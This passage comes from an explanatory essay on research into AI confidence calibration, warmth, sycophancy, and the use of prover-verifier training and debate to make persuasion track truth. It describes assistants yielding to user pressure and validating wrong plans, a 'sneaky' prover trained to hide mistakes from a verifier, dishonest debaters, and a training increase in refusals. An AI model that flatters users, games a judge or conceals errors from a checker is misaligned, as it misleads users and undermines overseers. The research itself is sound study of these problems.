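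The reward treats all levels of caution as equally common. But people who ask about drug interactions presumably want a very high chance of a right answer, so a developer might do better to give high confidence thresholds more weight on medical questions.

### Better calibrated models

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so low confidence was justified on those. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets. The AUC is again the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

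| Reward and questions | Right answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, similar questions | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only, similar questions | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and calibration, similar questions | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| No training, unfamiliar questions | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only, unfamiliar questions | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
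| Correctness and calibration, unfamiliar questions | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training for correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding the calibration penalty fixed much of that and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on questions similar to those in training. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence was still off by about 21 points on average, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

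In one variant of the method, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 500 examples of good reasoning about uncertainty before training it on mathematics. It became the best calibrated of their mathematics models, but it got only 43.8% of unfamiliar questions right, compared with 52.5% after training for correctness alone. They suspect that the fine-tuning erased some of what the model had learned.

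The penalty may also improve calibration without helping anyone pick out the errors. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied the same reward to a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Its calibration error fell during training, but its AUC didn't rise. The model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

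They trace this to how the models behaved before training. Three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model produces, so if a model almost always states 95% confidence, training has few chances to reinforce 40% when that would earn a higher reward.

To address this, Wang and colleagues first train the model to use the whole confidence scale, before applying a confidence reward. They collect 50 answers to each question and label each answer with the average of the share that were right and that answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. For a question the model gets right 60% of the time, a right answer is labelled 80% and a wrong one 30%. They fine-tune the model on equal numbers of answers at each confidence level, but train it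 to imitate the reasoning only in the right ones. Adding this step improved calibration and AUC across 16 tests for five different confidence rewards, with similar accuracy.

That would be useful for an assistant like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose confidence ratings in one test were nearly all between 90% and 100%. Other researchers are changing where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the model's words with a separate numerical readout, which users would see only if the developer displayed it. All of these results are about models, not the people who use them.

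### Rewarding what the listener concludes

Two projects from 2024 involved readers. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) treat an answer's confidence as how confident it seems to a listener, which depends partly on its tone and details. They had one model write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions and another model act as the listener, accepting or rejecting each response. They blanked out the answer itself so that the listener would judge each response by how it was written.

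They then trained the first model using a ranking of outcomes. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that the listener rejected tied for best. Right answers that the listener rejected ranked lower, and wrong answers that the listener accepted ranked last.

Five people then judged the answers Mistral-7B gave to 100 questions before and after this training. The researchers left out questions whose answers the judges already knew.

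| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

By the signal detection formulas, discrimination (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 1.1, and the acceptance threshold (c) rose from −0.85 to −0.33. These readers became warier and much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they accepted almost as many right answers as before. In the quiz with the friendly chatbot, by contrast, warmth seemed mainly to change how readily people accepted answers, right or wrong.

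This result rests on only five judges and about 80 answers from an old model. Some of the rejected answers were probably not claims. In a larger automated test, Mistral declined to answer 25% of questions after the training, up from 1%. Declining to answer avoids misleading readers but doesn't help them. On questions that invite misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, while the share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%.

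The training also changed the model's tone. Its answer to a question about the month of the Pearl Harbor attack was December, with a stated confidence of 100% and the explanation "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people may not want to work with such a teammate. They had rewarded the model for being believed when it was right, but not for being pleasant.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extended the idea to whole paragraphs, which may contain many claims. They sampled several paragraphs on a topic from Llama 2 7B and had a larger model merge them into one. The merged paragraph used phrases like "I am confident" for claims that appeared in most of the samples and gave rare claims a low percentage of confidence. They fine-tuned Llama on these merged paragraphs, then trained it with reinforcement learning.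 In this stage, a simulated reader saw only Llama's paragraph and assigned probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer.

Human readers' forecasts were also better calibrated with the new paragraphs. Their calibration error was 0.116, compared with 0.404 for paragraphs from a version trained only to be factual. Their accuracy was about the same (60.1% against 59.6%). The researchers had told the readers to ignore anything they already knew, so the experiment shows how well the text conveyed doubt, but not how ordinary users would combine it with their own knowledge.

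The calibrated version's paragraphs are tiring to read. One about tanagers gives a 75% likelihood that they are brightly colored and uses "50% sure" for a claim about their song. The calibrated version also hedges on correct answers. When the question was which gene is most often mutated in Tay–Sachs disease, the factual version correctly named HEXA, while the calibrated one gave HEXA a 70% chance and another gene 30%. But on a question about cell growth, the factual version gave a flatly wrong answer. The calibrated version also rated a wrong answer more likely, but it gave the right one a 10% chance and described the details as uncertain.

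How an assistant displays its uncertainty may matter as much as how well it estimates that uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks at different levels of detail in a large experiment with people. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more, with no sign that they caught more errors. Marks on the connections between claims led people to click on fewer sources and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. A single mark for the whole answer made people less sure of their own final answers.

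Retraining an assistant can also make a user's experience with it out of date. Someone who has learned that the assistant's "probably" means very little will undervalue the word after retraining has made it informative. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that developers disclose such changes so that users can adjust how much they rely on the model.

### Where warmth ends and sycophancy begins

Separating warmth from sycophancy requires a way to tell a kind reply from a sycophantic one. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling a reply sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, the reply moves toward it, and this makes the reply less truthful, less critical or less complete than it should be. Under this definition, sympathy alone isn't sycophantic, nor is changing position because of new evidence.

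Suppose the father with the leftover antibiotics gets the reply "Give them with food so they don't upset his stomach." By this rule, the reply is sycophantic because, though every word may be true, it goes along with the father's plan and leaves out the one thing he needs to know.

Li and colleagues have tried their rule on only 48 examples, so we don't yet know how consistently people would apply it.

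### An instruction to put accuracy first

The simplest way to make a warm assistant more candid is to tell it to be accurate. Such an instruction had already made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested how it affects an assistant's kindness. Their benchmark has 500 scenarios. In each, a simulated user talks to an assistant for five turns and presses harder over time for a particular answer. Another model then judges the whole conversation.

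Of the scenarios, 390 test whether the assistant is sycophantic, for example by dropping a sound position because the user insists, or by praising work that doesn't deserve it. The other 110 test what the researchers call calibrated validation, which means acknowledging what the user has shared without exaggerating it, and leaving personal decisions to the user.

With an ordinary prompt, the eight models tested were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations, and seven of them failed on validation in 5.5% or fewer. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy failures by 24 to 57 percentage points but increased validation failures in all eight models, significantly in five. About half of the new validation failures were severe, meaning they shaped the whole reply.

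The researchers also wrote a third prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, and tried it on four models. The results for two of those models are below.

| Model and prompt | Sycophancy failures | Validation failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
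| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The combined prompt removed well over half of the sycophancy in these two models without making either colder, but it left more sycophancy than the accuracy prompt did. The father with the antibiotics would be better off with a cold correction than a wrong answer given kindly, so a developer might accept some coldness on medical questions. But someone who feels dismissed may stop reading before the advice about when to call a doctor.

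Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the combined prompt against their own scoring rules, so its results probably overstate its benefit. The users were simulated and the judge was a model, although its scores agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other's. The results also come from prompting, so they don't show what training would do. The researchers advise against using their judge as a reward in training, because a model could learn to score well on the judge's interpretation of ten rules without becoming more honest or kind.

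Of the sycophancy failures the judge cited, 94% came after the assistant's first reply, so developers who test with single questions will miss most of them.

### When a model stops yielding to good reasons

If the woman with the bad back tells her assistant, "My pharmacist says these are both NSAIDs," it should change its answer. It should keep a correct answer if she only asks, "Are you sure?" Training against sycophancy can make the assistant less likely to change its answer in either case.

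In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often four small open models gave in to pressure and how often they accepted correction. When a model got a question right, the researchers suggested a wrong answer and asked if it was sure. When it got one wrong, they gave it a reference note that supported the right answer. Before any special training, Llama 3.1 gave up right answers under pressure 70.5% of the time and corrected wrong ones after reading a note 60.7% of the time.

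They then used preference training to teach the models to keep right answers under pressure, correct wrong ones when given evidence, or do both. Here are some of the changes for Llama 3.1, in percentage points.

| What the training taught | Questions | Yielding to pressure | Updating on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep right answers | Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Keep right answers | Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 |
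| Both | Fact-checking | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Both | Obscure facts | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Both | Numerical reasoning | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Teaching the model to resist pressure made it much less willing to correct its own mistakes on the fact-checking questions. On obscure facts, the same method improved both its resistance to pressure and its willingness to correct mistakes. Teaching both at once usually helped, but 7 of the 16 combinations of four models and four question sets still failed to improve on both. Qwen3, which yielded to pressure least before training, yielded more on every question set after training meant to make it yield less.

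One reason may be that the models use largely the same neurons for yielding and updating. On questions about misconceptions, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the 50 that contributed most to updating. Changing those neurons to reduce yielding will tend to reduce updating too.

Every note in this experiment supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would have got full marks. The results therefore don't distinguish a model that weighs evidence from one that defers to anything that looks like a source, including a bad source cited by a user who is wrong.

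Larger models may be less prone to the problem. Pulipaka and colleagues' rules also require an assistant to change its position when the user supplies good evidence, and none of the eight models broke that rule under either the ordinary or the accuracy prompt. But an instruction is a milder intervention than retraining, and the evidence in those scenarios may have been hard to miss.

### How developers train a character

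Companies that make assistants have tried to combine warmth and candor in the character they train. In 2024 Anthropic described a method for training Claude on a list of traits, which included wanting a warm relationship with people and being willing to disagree with views that seemed factually mistaken. Claude wrote messages that would bring out a trait, wrote several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic then used the rankings for preference training. The description gave no figures for whether Claude became more candid. A model that ranks its own replies may also miss the same mistakes it made when writing them.

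When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, a few months after the withdrawn GPT-4o update, it said it had scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. In its own tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. Many users then complained that GPT-5 felt cold, and within about a week OpenAI made it friendlier, adding touches such as "Good question". It reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests.

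The tone changed without a change in measured agreement, which is the kind of separation one would hope for. But OpenAI gave no details of those tests. Because they examined only the model's replies, they don't show whether reading "Good question" makes a user more likely to believe what follows, as seemed to happen with the friendly chatbot in the multiple-choice quiz.

The results for 2026 models give some independent support. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 were about equally sycophantic, at 27.4% and 26.2%, but Grok failed on validation in 26.4% of the relevant conversations and Astra in only 0.9%. So a low rate of sycophancy doesn't require coldness. We can't tell which part of OpenAI's training produced this result, and Astra's rate of sycophancy still needs to fall considerably.

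### Making persuasion depend on truth

For clear writing and persuasive skill, researchers have instead tried rewarding a model for convincing someone, in a contest designed so that it is easier to argue convincingly for the truth than for a falsehood.

In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to get right answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to check. So they trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, which judged whether solutions were correct. In some rounds they rewarded the prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in others, when it played a "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that did. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, so each new trick eventually stopped working.

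As training went on, people with little time to check also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The same procedure also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes.

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it would have if trained for correctness alone. A user who can't check anything may be worse off as a result, because she would prefer the more accurate answer to the more readable one. The method also needs problems with known answers, which is why the researchers used mathematics.

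In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models argued for different answers to a question about a story. The judge couldn't read the story but could see quotations that software had verified against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive by having each produce several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win. Judges became more accurate as a result.

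In the quiz with paid persuaders, by contrast, no opponent offset Claude's skill. In a debate, both sides become more skilled, and the side arguing for the truth has more evidence to use. The checked quotations probably mattered a great deal too, because a debater who invented one would have been caught at once.

Later results suggest debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that weaker models judged better with debates than with a single adviser. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. Results on other tasks were mixed.

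A 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues used disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate instead of stories, which is closer to everyday use. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing from one, by up to about 10%. This was a smaller gain than judges made with the stories.

Theorists have a more basic worry, which is that a dishonest debater could break a false claim into so many steps that the honest one can't find the faulty step, even knowing there must be one. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem under certain assumptions, but that is a mathematical result, not an experiment with people.

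Debate also takes more effort to read. Someone with back pain wants to know whether to take the tablet and is unlikely to read two models arguing about it. A developer could run the debate during training, with a model as judge, and show users only the winning answer. Users would then depend on how good the judge was, as they already do with preference training.

### Which separations hold for people

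| Trait | Shown in models | Shown in people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Scoring-rule rewards cut calibration error at similar accuracy | In small 2024 tests, readers accepted about half as many wrong answers, and their forecasts were better calibrated | More refusals to answer, tiresome hedging, sometimes ruder replies |
| Warmth | A prompt for accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy without colder replies | No test yet of whether users reject more errors | Some sycophancy remains, and training against it can make models stubborn |
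| Clear, persuasive argument | Provers learned to write solutions that a weaker model could check | People checked solutions and judged debates more accurately | About half of the gain in accuracy, or two arguments to read |
| Attention | Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of claims without making models less persuasive | Opinions moved as much as before, but nobody measured which false claims people believed | None clear so far |

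The evidence that training can separate the benefit from the harm is strongest for confidence and clear argument, because in both cases people did better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. But both results come from narrow settings. Readers in the confidence experiments either had to set aside what they knew or answered only questions they knew nothing about, and the arguments concerned mathematics and short stories, where researchers had the answers.

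The evidence from models on warmth is encouraging, including the finding that adaptive tone training made Llama more resistant to users' opinions. But no experiment has compared how people with mistaken beliefs respond to a warm assistant before and after it gets such training. Researchers would need to count how many people give up a mistaken belief and how many wrongly give up a true one.

The remedies may also interfere with each other. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' model conveyed its confidence better but also became ruder. Training a model to hold its position may make it state doubtful answers more firmly, which would reduce the benefit of a scoring-rule reward. Confidence, warmth and clarity all affect the same reply, so a developer who fixes them in separate experiments will still have to test whether the woman with the naproxen gets a reply that is sure enough to stop her, kind enough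 that she asks about the alternative, and clear enough that she could explain it to someone else.
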